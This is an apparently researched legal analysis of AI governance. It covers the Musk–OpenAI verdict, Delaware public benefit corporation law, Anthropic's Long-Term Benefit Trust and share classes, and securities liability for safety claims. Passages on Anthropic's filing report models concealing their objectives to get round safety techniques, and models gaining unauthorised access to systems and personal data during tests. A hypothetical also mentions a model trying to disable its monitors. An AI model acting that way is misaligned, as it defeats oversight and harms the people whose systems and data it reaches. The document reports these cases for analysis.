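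It makes sense to give the state more time than a donor, because the attorney general acts for the public, who cannot be expected to follow a charity's affairs, while a large donor can ask questions and stop giving. But the extra seven years help only if the attorney general's office learns of a change and wants to act. A relator, who sues in the attorney general's name with the state's permission, could also argue for the ten-year limit. That would make the permission even more useful to a critic who has waited too long.

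### Musk's prospects on appeal

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Appeals courts overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only when they are clearly wrong.

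This case is unusual because its jury was advisory. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The Ninth Circuit would review the judge's findings instead, so the judge's written reasons matter more than the jury's quick, unanimous verdict.

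An appeal may also have to wait, because a party normally cannot appeal until the trial court has dealt with every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them. Gonzalez Rogers had postponed antitrust claims by Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk, to a second phase of the case. In late November 2026, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news service, still described the case as a defeat for Musk. If he won on appeal, he would probably face another trial over whether his gifts had created a trust.

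### Does the result reward patient looting?

Musk said the ruling would create "a precedent to loot charities" and discourage people from giving. He has a point about slow changes, but the precedent is narrower than he claimed, because the jury decided what one unusually well-informed donor knew. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, served on its board and received the terms of its for-profit partnership before the public did. Someone who gave $5,000 in 2016 and read only OpenAI's website could argue much more convincingly than Musk that they learned the truth later, though they would find it harder to prove they had attached a condition to the gift.

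Time limits also protect people who had no part in the original decision. By 2026, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and thousands of people had taken jobs there. A court order stopping the 2019 transfer within a few months would have disrupted little, but dismantling the business seven years later would have cost employees and investors far more. Witnesses would also have had to remember conversations from 2015.

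OpenAI's other main complaint was that Musk was a competitor. It called his suit part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk launched xAI about a year and a half before suing, and he later offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building his own for-profit AI company. His companies also have a separate antitrust suit against OpenAI in Texas, with a trial set for March 2027.

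However, a bad motive does not make a claim false. Few people without a commercial interest could have paid for a case like this, and it brought out evidence, including Brockman's notes, that the public would probably not have seen otherwise. A time limit is also a poor way to stop competitors from abusing the courts, because it would have blocked a retired teacher who waited as long as Musk did but allowed Musk's suit if he had founded xAI and sued in 2021. An attorney general deciding whether to authorise a relator can consider the relator's motives directly, and can keep control of the case if only a competitor is willing to pay for it.

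## The public benefit clause in a company's certificate

Anthropic's promise to benefit humanity is a public benefit clause in its certificate of incorporation. Because Anthropic was never a charity, the rules that let attorneys general, the IRS and some donors police a charity's purpose don't apply to it. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over how directors weigh the promise. Such a clause does more to protect directors who put the mission ahead of profit than to make them do so, and no court is known to have enforced one.

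### What Delaware requires

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in August 2013, according to Practical Law (2020), a legal reference service. Its rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation law, under *Public Benefit Corporations* in the Delaware Code. On matters those sections don't cover, a PBC follows the same law as any other Delaware corporation.

The certificate must name at least one specific public benefit, and its heading must state that the company is a PBC. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The effect can be artistic, medical, scientific or technological, among other kinds, so almost any useful business could name one. An AI developer could use the clause to commit itself to publishing its safety tests. Anthropic's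 clause is about developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good and doesn't mention safety or openness.

Directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit named in the certificate, but the statute does not rank the three. For example, a board could lawfully release a new model in March to earn an extra $2 billion, or test it until June, as long as it had considered all three. OpenAI's certificate is stricter on safety and security issues, because it requires directors to consider only the mission.

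At least every two years, the company must send stockholders a progress statement that includes the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of the results. The board picks the objectives and standards, so it could measure "responsible development" by counting safety papers and leave out how often the company cut a test short. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require it, although a company with as many stockholders as Anthropic could hardly keep the statement private.

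### How the statute protects directors

Under section 365, a director's decision about the balance satisfies the director's duties if the director is informed and has no conflict of interest, and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares. At the offer price, each stake was worth about $20 billion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could still vote as a disinterested director on whether to release a model that would raise the share price.

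The protection also covers directors who give up profit. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that it chose not to develop image and video generators so it could use its computing power for research and safety. A stockholder who sued over the lost sales would probably lose.

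Even a director who got the balance wrong would be unlikely to pay damages. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from damages for mistakes, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, failing to balance the three interests does not count as either for a director without a conflict of interest, unless the certificate provides otherwise. A court could still order the company to change course.

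Section 365 also states that the public benefit clause gives directors no duty to the people the benefit is meant to serve. If Anthropic carelessly released a dangerous model, someone harmed by it might sue under ordinary injury law but could not sue for breach of the promise to benefit humanity.

### What it takes to sue Anthropic

Stockholders can sue over the balance only if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, owning at least $2 million worth is also enough.

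Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each, so a plaintiff would need 24,097 shares to hold at least $2 million in stock. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*), so a 2% stake would have cost about $30 billion, or 15,000 times as much. Before the listing, a plaintiff could qualify only by holding 2%.

Going public therefore made it much easier to sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the mission. Twenty-five employees with $80,000 of stock each could sue together, and so could a foundation or a pension fund. This is a reason to worry less that the listing will push Anthropic towards profit, but investors who think the company spends too much on safety can use the same low threshold.

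Most suits under this right would be derivative, meaning that the stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. A derivative plaintiff must already have owned stock when the directors made the decision being challenged, so a safety group could not wait for a reckless release and then buy its 24,097 shares.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its mission, could not bring the suit because its single share, which has no financial value, falls far below either threshold. The Trust can replace directors it disagrees with, but it would need another stockholder to sue them.

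### The closest ruling so far

The Delaware Court of Chancery showed how hard these suits are to win when it dismissed *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management* on 29 July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. When MPower was short of cash in early 2025, two of its lenders offered a rescue that let them convert debt into stock at $2.25 a share, which could have given them 85% of the company. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal.

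Other stockholders sued, mainly because they thought the committee had not looked hard enough for a better offer. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must normally seek the highest price. The court held that this duty does not apply to a PBC's directors because it conflicts with the three-way balance, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026).

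The stockholders then failed to defeat any of the three conditions that protect directors. They conceded that the committee had no conflict. Their complaint about the search for offers concerned only the stockholders' money, and they alleged nothing about the students or the public benefit. They did not argue that the deal was so one-sided that no reasonable person would accept it.

This dispute was about money, so it left open what a court would do if directors ignored the mission. But it suggests how a stockholder worried about safety would have to argue. According to Morrison Foerster, a plaintiff who claims a board was uninformed must show that it unreasonably failed to learn about all three interests. Read strictly, that standard would defeat a claim that directors carefully studied the profits from a new model but never asked about its dangers. A later court might well avoid such an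 odd result, since a board that considers only one of the interests has not balanced them.

*Drakes Landing* is more useful to a board that wants to refuse money. Twitter's directors could not safely turn down Elon Musk's high offer in 2022. Anthropic's directors could reject a rich buyer they did not trust with its models, and the ruling makes it less likely that stockholders could punish them for it.

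### How a company rewords or drops the clause

Until 2020, a Delaware company needed the votes of two-thirds of its stock to become a public benefit corporation, or to remove or change its public benefit clause. The 2013 act also gave stockholders who objected to the company becoming one appraisal rights, which let them make the company buy their shares at a price a court considers fair. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still has section 363 under the heading "votes required; appraisal rights".

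In 2020 the legislature removed both rules. Section 363 now only forbids mergers between nonprofits and PBCs. Changing the clause follows the ordinary procedure, in which the directors propose the amendment, holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it, and the company files it with the state. The same act strengthened the protection for directors and extended the ownership threshold to every kind of suit over the directors' duty to balance interests.

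A reasonable argument for making it easier to drop a public benefit is that investors are more willing to let a company adopt one if they can abandon it later. The change may therefore have produced more PBCs, but it also weakened each one's promise. A company can require a stricter vote in its own certificate, so readers can check there to see how firm its promise is.

xAI's quiet exit in 2024 took place under Nevada's law, not Delaware's, but it shows how little the public may hear about such a change. It came less than three months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The public, for whom xAI had been required to report on its impact, had no vote on the decision.

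Anthropic was still a private company when it reworded its public benefit after 2021. Willison explains that outsiders learned the details from certificates that Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, obtained from Delaware. Anthropic could not change the clause so quietly now, because its shares trade on Nasdaq and a listed company has to tell investors when it amends its certificate.

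The rewording gave directors more freedom. Under the 2021 text, a critic could ask whether Anthropic's products were improving culture or society. "Long term benefit" is much harder to test, because directors can defend a product that does harm now by pointing to a benefit decades away. The new wording also gives them a better reason to delay a profitable model that might cause a disaster later. Both versions include developing advanced AI in the public benefit, so directors who wanted to stop developing it altogether would probably need to change the clause first.

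### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic added its own controls to make up for the weak statute. These controls depend on who elects the directors, which matters more in practice than who can sue them. The table combines the description in Anthropic's S-1 with details from Lichtenberg.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
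| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

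The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the Class F and Class A stockholders elect the other three. Since Class F has 50.1% of the votes, the founders can fill all three without anyone else's support.

The founders own roughly 9% of the company by value, far less than their share of the voting power. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share, so four people can settle most questions that come before stockholders. If they cannot reach a majority, the share votes in the same proportions as Class A, which could let outside investors decide.

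Class T has no end date, but Class F ends once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying or selling too many shares. After Class F ends, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at one meeting, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), another Reuters story.

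The founders also have enough votes to approve a new public benefit clause without the support of any outside investor, unless Anthropic's certificate sets a higher threshold. But the board has to propose the amendment first, and the trust chooses most of the board.

### Why the designers wanted a trust

Three lawyers who helped design the trust, John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They began with a gap in public benefit corporation law. The statute allows directors to put the public first, but ordinarily only stockholders elect them, so directors who do so may lose their seats. The trust adds a second group of voters who have no financial stake in the company.

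Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have the right incentives at "key junctures", when its decisions could affect people far beyond the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The certificate Anthropic adopted in September 2026 requires it to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

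The designers also wanted to protect stockholders from the trustees, so they let a supermajority of stockholders override the trust. They made the required share grow over time, as Anthropic gained experience and its technology became more powerful. They called the trust a "modest experiment", which is fairer than many of its admirers' descriptions. But the designers were hardly neutral, since Berger and Simmerman's law firm also represented Anthropic in its share sale.

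The trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Trustees who thought a model was unsafe could advise the board to hold it back, and could replace directors who refused. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

A majority of board seats also helps the trust only if it fills them. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026 and that the seat was still empty on 7 October. The trust's directors then held three of the six occupied seats, and under the certificate then in force, Dario Amodei could normally break a tie. By leaving the seat empty, the trust gave up for about five months the majority that was supposed to be its main power.

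### Who can override the trust

The answer changed in 2026, and the listing moved the power from investors towards people who work at Anthropic.

| Decision | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Choosing new trustees | The existing trustees |
| Ending or changing the trust, before the listing | A supermajority of stockholders, without the trustees' consent |
| Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock, under the September 2026 certificate | The trust itself, and a supermajority of several classes of stock |
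| Overruling the trust, after the listing | The founders and the employees together |

The second row comes from the designers, who described the vote only as a growing supermajority. loops found no clause in the September certificate that let stockholders override the trust, and concluded that this power must come from the trust's governing agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement by early October, so outsiders could not check the percentage.

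The last row gives Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the prospectus. This reading fits the limited role of the Class E shares, which let employees vote on what Popular AI calls "specified protections". Public investors cannot overrule the trust on their own, even unanimously, because the founders control a majority of the general vote.

Requiring the employees' consent may be a weak check on the founders. Many employees joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they know more about its models than investors do, but they also own valuable stock, and the founders are their bosses. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of the company's employees sided with him against the directors. If Anthropic's trustees chose a board that dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders might well win a staff vote to overrule the trustees.

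### Whether the trust has any real power

Stein-Perlman had doubted the trust long before the listing. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic was asking the public to rely on the trust while keeping its terms private.

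He became somewhat less worried after reading the certificate. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he wrote that the Class T protections seemed consistent with a genuine attempt to give the trust some independence, though he could not tell whether they were enough. His complaint about secrecy has held up better than his suggestion that the trust is powerless, since trustees who can replace most of a board can cause a company serious trouble even if someone may later overrule them.

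Mowshowitz worries instead that the trustees may not want to use their power for safety. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October 2026 it had four members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Their independence from the AI industry is valuable, but none of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, so they would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

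That makes the founders' power harder to judge. If the founders care more about safety than the trustees do, their ability to overrule the trust could protect the mission. But it would also leave the mission dependent on the judgement of the seven people the trust was supposed to check.

### The "Ben and Jerry's risk"

Investors have the opposite fear, that a trust or nonprofit with lasting control will harm the company and be impossible to remove. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter called this the "Ben and Jerry's risk" in a 2026 paper.

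The consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to let an independent board look after the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and several US states sold investments in Unilever in protest. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, and the independent board sued Unilever. Unilever's stockholders bore the cost of a dispute with directors they had not chosen.

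An AI developer's guardian could do far more damage to investors than an ice cream company's board, because it can choose the directors of the whole company. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. They thought this gave investors a way out, but not that it resolved the conflict between mission and profit. OpenAI's investors have no such vote over the nonprofit. Fortune quoted a prediction that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares at a good price, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreements.

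The argument is much more persuasive as advice to investors than as advice to the public. A trust matters most when safety is very expensive, which is also when investors have the most reason to abolish the trust. If the directors chosen by the trustees wanted to withhold a model worth $200 billion in sales, a supermajority requirement would protect them from a few angry investors, but not if nearly every investor wanted the money.

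Anthropic's listing has also weakened the comparison. If Mowshowitz is right about the S-1, the founders and employees now control the escape route that Fried and Reiter praised, and outside investors cannot use it without them. Buyers did not seem to mind, paying $81 billion for Anthropic's shares at a price above the range the company had first proposed. Fear of an unaccountable guardian did not stop the sale, though buyers might have paid more for shares with ordinary voting rights.

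## Safety statements in securities filings

Unlike the public, investors who bought Anthropic's shares can sue for damages if the company misled them about safety and they lost money as a result. But breaking a promise doesn't violate securities law unless the company misled investors. If Anthropic accurately described its safety tests in November 2026 and abandoned them the following March, people who bought shares in November would probably have no claim unless the company had already planned the change.

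### Two ways for investors to sue

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies to the registration statement (the S-1 with all its amendments) as it read on the day it took effect, which for Anthropic was 18 November 2026. Investors can sue if that text misstated a material (important) fact, or left out one that SEC rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled.

The company is liable even for an honest mistake, and most buyers do not have to prove that they read the document. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly and reasonably believed the text. Directors, including those elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, therefore have a personal reason to check safety claims before an offering.

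Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, applies much more broadly, to any misleading statement in connection with buying or selling securities. It can cover an interview or a safety policy on a website, but investors have to prove more.

| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The registration statement | Any statement connected with trading in the company's securities |
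| Who can sue | Buyers of shares from the registered offering | People who bought or sold the securities |
| The company's state of mind | Irrelevant | It knew the statement was false, or was reckless |
| Reliance on the statement | Usually no need to prove it | Necessary, though courts often presume it for widely traded shares |
| Time limit | One year from discovery, and three years from the offering | Two years from discovery, and five years from the violation |

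The SEC can bring its own cases without showing that any investor lost money, and for some claims it only has to prove carelessness. A person injured by a dangerous model cannot use either rule to get compensation.

Section 11 also leaves out many investors, because it protects only people who can trace their shares to the registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Anthropic (2026) closed a private placement on the same day as its public offering. Investors in a private placement buy unregistered shares, so they would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 instead. People who buy on Nasdaq will have a similar problem once employees and early investors start selling their shares there, because buyers can seldom tell which shares came from the offering.

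### What Anthropic told investors about safety

On the cover of its S-1, Anthropic says its status as a public benefit corporation is "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. The cover describes only the company's legal duty to balance its mission with profit, and does not promise to put the mission first. The founders write more warmly in their letter to investors, calling Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

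Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He understood it to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but would adopt the rest of a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry did. On that reading, an investor could hardly claim later that the company had promised to slow down alone.

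Anthropic's risk factors, the section of its filing that lists threats to its business, run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's share sale, according to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). Anthropic includes the possibility that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but does not estimate the probability. It attributes this concern to people "both within our organization" and outside it. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the passage at length.

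Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic's ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline as a result", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

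Anthropic also disclosed actual failures. Mills reported that four of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

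### Vague commitments, opinions and facts

A false statement supports a claim only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts consider both the probability and the size of an event that may never happen. If there were a 1% chance that an AI disaster would make Anthropic's shares worthless, and the company were worth about $1.5 trillion, the expected loss would be about $15 billion, which a reasonable investor would want to know about.

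Only losses to investors count in a securities case. A disaster that killed a million people would matter only to the extent that it affected the share price. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus, because the existing one contains little about risks to people other than investors. Companies could publish such a document voluntarily, but without a new law the public would have no right to damages if it were false.

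Many statements about safety are too vague to support a lawsuit. Courts call general optimism "puffery" and assume that reasonable investors ignore it. A "commitment" to safety is probably puffery, and so is a claim to be driven by values. Critics of Anthropic would have a better argument than critics of most companies because, as Ortutay notes, Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety. That would make it awkward for the company to tell a judge that investors don't care about safety.

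A more precise promise can support a fraud claim if the company never meant to keep it. In *Wharf v. United International Holdings* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a Hong Kong company committed securities fraud by selling an option to buy 10% of its cable business while secretly planning not to honour it. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, according to Ortutay. A court could easily check whether Anthropic had handed over the stock, but an investor suing for fraud would have to prove that the company did not intend to hand it over when it made the pledge.

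Statements of opinion get more protection than statements of fact. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine it, such as a warning from its own lawyers.

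The same reasoning would apply if an AI developer wrote that it believed its safeguards were adequate. Investors would reasonably assume that someone had tested them. The opinion could be misleading if the developer's own testers had reported that the safeguards failed half the time, even if the chief executive sincerely disagreed.

The table applies these rules to four statements in Anthropic's S-1.

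| Statement | How a court would probably treat it | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| A "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility | Puffery | Very little |
| "We believe that frontier AI companies must invest in safety and alignment" | Opinion | Anthropic did not believe it |
| Safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" | Warning that includes a fact | Anthropic hid a far more serious failure |
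| No evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks | Fact | Anthropic had such evidence |

### When a company says nothing

A company can usually stay silent under Rule 10b-5, but it may not mislead investors by telling them only part of the truth. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), investors sued a company whose subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil. The company had not discussed an international rule on shipping fuel that threatened demand for the subsidiary's tanks, and its shares fell about 41% when it revealed a drop in business. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that leaving out information, even information that SEC rules require, violates Rule 10b-5 only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

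Section 11 is stricter because it expressly covers facts that the company had to disclose but did not. An AI developer therefore takes a greater legal risk by omitting a failed safety test from the prospectus for its first share sale than from a later quarterly report.

One word can make the difference between silence and a half-truth. Anthropic's S-1 states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the directors. Ortutay reported, however, that one of those directors cannot join or leave the board without the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Someone who read only the cover might overestimate the trust's power. But courts read a prospectus as a whole, so "generally" would be a good defence as long as Anthropic explained the exception elsewhere.

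Anthropic's filing addresses extinction in a sentence about "concerns", which is much less alarming than the estimate given by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. The State of AI, a small news site, argued before the filing that if Anthropic described the risk as its own staff did, it would give plaintiffs' lawyers a damaging admission, but if it played the risk down, its head of alignment science would be publicly contradicting the filing.

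The second danger is probably smaller than the site suggested. Investors already knew what Amodei and some of his staff thought, and courts seldom let investors claim that a company hid something widely known. Employees can also disagree with their company's forecast without making the company's account false. Evidence unknown to outsiders, such as internal records of a model's repeated attempts to disable its monitors, would be much more useful to a plaintiff.

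### How a warning protects a company that loosens a commitment

In 1995, Congress protected many company forecasts from private suits if the company identifies them as forecasts and adds meaningful warnings. The protection does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic can use it for forecasts in its later reports but not in its prospectus.

Warnings can still help a company in a first offering. Under an older judge-made rule called "bespeaks caution", a forecast is not misleading if it comes with specific warnings about why it may fail. Mills quotes Anthropic's warning that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Investors who later complained that safety work had fallen behind would have to explain why the warning did not count as notice.

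Suppose a developer says in its prospectus that it spends eight weeks testing each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and warns that competition might force it to shorten the tests. Four months later, it announces that it will cut the tests to two weeks. A model then helps someone plan an attack, and the shares collapse. People who bought shares in the offering would probably lose if they sued, because the eight-week statement was true when the registration statement took effect and the developer had warned that the tests might get shorter.

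Their case would be much stronger if the directors had approved the shorter tests a week before the offering. The prospectus would then have presented a decision they had already made as a mere possibility. Facebook similarly warned in its 2016 annual report that outsiders could misuse people's data, when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue over the warning. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but then dismissed the case without ruling on it.

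This is a good reason for Anthropic to write that its safeguards "have been" circumvented, not just that they could be. The wording protects the company and gives readers useful information.

The developer could also be sued if it kept advertising eight weeks of tests after cutting them to two. Investors could not use Section 11, because the statement became false only after the offering, but people who bought shares after the cut could sue under Rule 10b-5. The safest course for the company's lawyers would be to announce the cut or never to mention a number of weeks.

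Anthropic often changes its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) calls it a "voluntary framework", and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. An investor who read this could not easily claim to have relied on the policy staying the same. But a false statement that Anthropic was following the current version could still mislead investors.

Ortutay reported that Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, expects the listing to bring out much more information, because investors will ask questions and companies will want their trust. He is probably right about the amount, but the information is less certain to include firm commitments, since a company takes less legal risk by warning that its tests may be too short than by stating how long they will be.

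### What a false safety statement could cost Anthropic

Section 11 damages start from the price the investor paid, up to the offering price of $83 a share. A court then subtracts what the shares were worth when the investor sued, or the sale price if the investor sold before suing. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The table shows the result if a false safety statement caused the price to fall to $90 or $60.

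| Price paid | Value when the investor sues | Actual loss | Section 11 damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | $90 | None | None |
| $111.50 | $90 | $21.50 | None |
| $83 | $60 | $23 | $23 |
| $111.50 | $60 | $51.50 | $23 |

A buyer who still holds the shares cannot recover damages under section 11 while they are worth $83 or more, even if the prospectus was false. The shares would have to fall about 15% from the first day's closing price before Anthropic owed those buyers anything under section 11. The investor who paid $111.50 could try to recover the loss that section 11 doesn't cover under Rule 10b-5, but would have to prove that Anthropic knew the statement was false or was reckless.

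Anthropic could owe at most about $22.5 billion on the main offering of 980 million shares, which sold at $23 each. The underwriters used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brings the total to 1.127 billion shares and the maximum to about $25.9 billion. Existing stockholders sold almost 24 million of the shares, but Anthropic is liable for those as well.

Anthropic would owe less if it proved that something else caused part of the fall in its share price. If the price dropped by $23 and a general slump in technology shares caused $15 of that, investors could recover the other $8 a share, or about $9 billion in total. Lawyers on both sides would hire economists to argue over the split. Most such cases settle for a small part of the possible damages.

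Still, the sums are far larger than the fines for a faulty charity registration or tax return, so Anthropic's general counsel would much more easily persuade managers to correct a sentence that could cost $20 billion.

However, Anthropic would pay the money to investors, so its remaining stockholders would in effect pay the former ones. A court would not order the company to spend any of the money on safety or to restore a test it had dropped.

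### Mines, dams and health insurance

Investors have sued over safety statements in other industries for years, usually after a disaster. They have done best when a company published figures or factual claims that turned out to be false.

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine's owner, Massey Energy, had told investors that it put safety first and that its injury rate was lower than the industry's. Investors alleged that the published rates were false. A federal judge refused to dismiss their suit in 2012, and Massey's new owner later settled it for $265 million. The money went to people who had bought Massey shares, and the miners' families had separate claims.

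Prosecutors had less success with vaguer statements. After the explosion, Massey told investors that it did not condone violations of mine safety rules and that it strove to comply with them at all times. The government charged its chief executive, Don Blankenship, with lying to investors in those statements. In 2015 a jury acquitted him of those charges, though it convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety rules. It would be equally hard to convict an AI developer of lying to investors for saying that it "strives" to be safe.

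Vale, a Brazilian mining company, made a claim that was easier to check when it told investors in its sustainability reports that all its dams had certificates of stability. In January 2019 its dam near the town of Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC sued in 2022, alleging that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent certificates. Vale settled the following year for $55.9 million, about 1.4% of the more than $4 billion in value that its shares had lost.

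Vale made many of the claims in sustainability reports rather than a prospectus, so an AI developer's published safety report could expose it to a similar case. Boeing paid the SEC $200 million in 2022 over an even less formal document, a press release assuring the public that its 737 MAX was as safe as any aeroplane that had ever flown. The SEC found that Boeing already knew the aircraft's flight-control software was a safety problem.

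The health insurer Cigna won *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a suit by investors over its statements about complying with the rules for Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. Cigna had told investors that it had policies and procedures to comply, but in January 2016 regulators found serious failures and stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers. A federal appeals court in New York called the suit "a creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud". The judges thought Cigna's statements were too general for any investor to rely on.

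Cigna had also described the rules as complex and changing, which the court read as a sign of caution. Anthropic's statements about its safeguards are similarly cautious. A plaintiff would have a better chance suing over Anthropic's account of how its models broke into other organisations' systems, because internal records could show whether that account was true.

The ruling is hard on investors, since a company that says it has compliance procedures presumably wants them to believe the procedures work. But if investors could sue over every general statement about compliance, they could claim damages for almost any failure, and companies would probably say less.

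### Cases about exaggerated claims for AI

The SEC's best-known AI cases are about companies that exaggerated what their technology could do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about using AI. Presto Automation, which sold voice-ordering systems to restaurants, settled in January 2025 without a fine. It had claimed that its product eliminated the need for people to take orders, but staff had to help with the vast majority of orders.

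Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. He had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the authorities, workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand. Nate was a private company, and a developer can commit securities fraud long before it files an S-1.

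These cases were relatively simple because investigators could compare each claim with what the product did at the time. A claim that a model is safe is much harder to test. Two competent, honest researchers can disagree about whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

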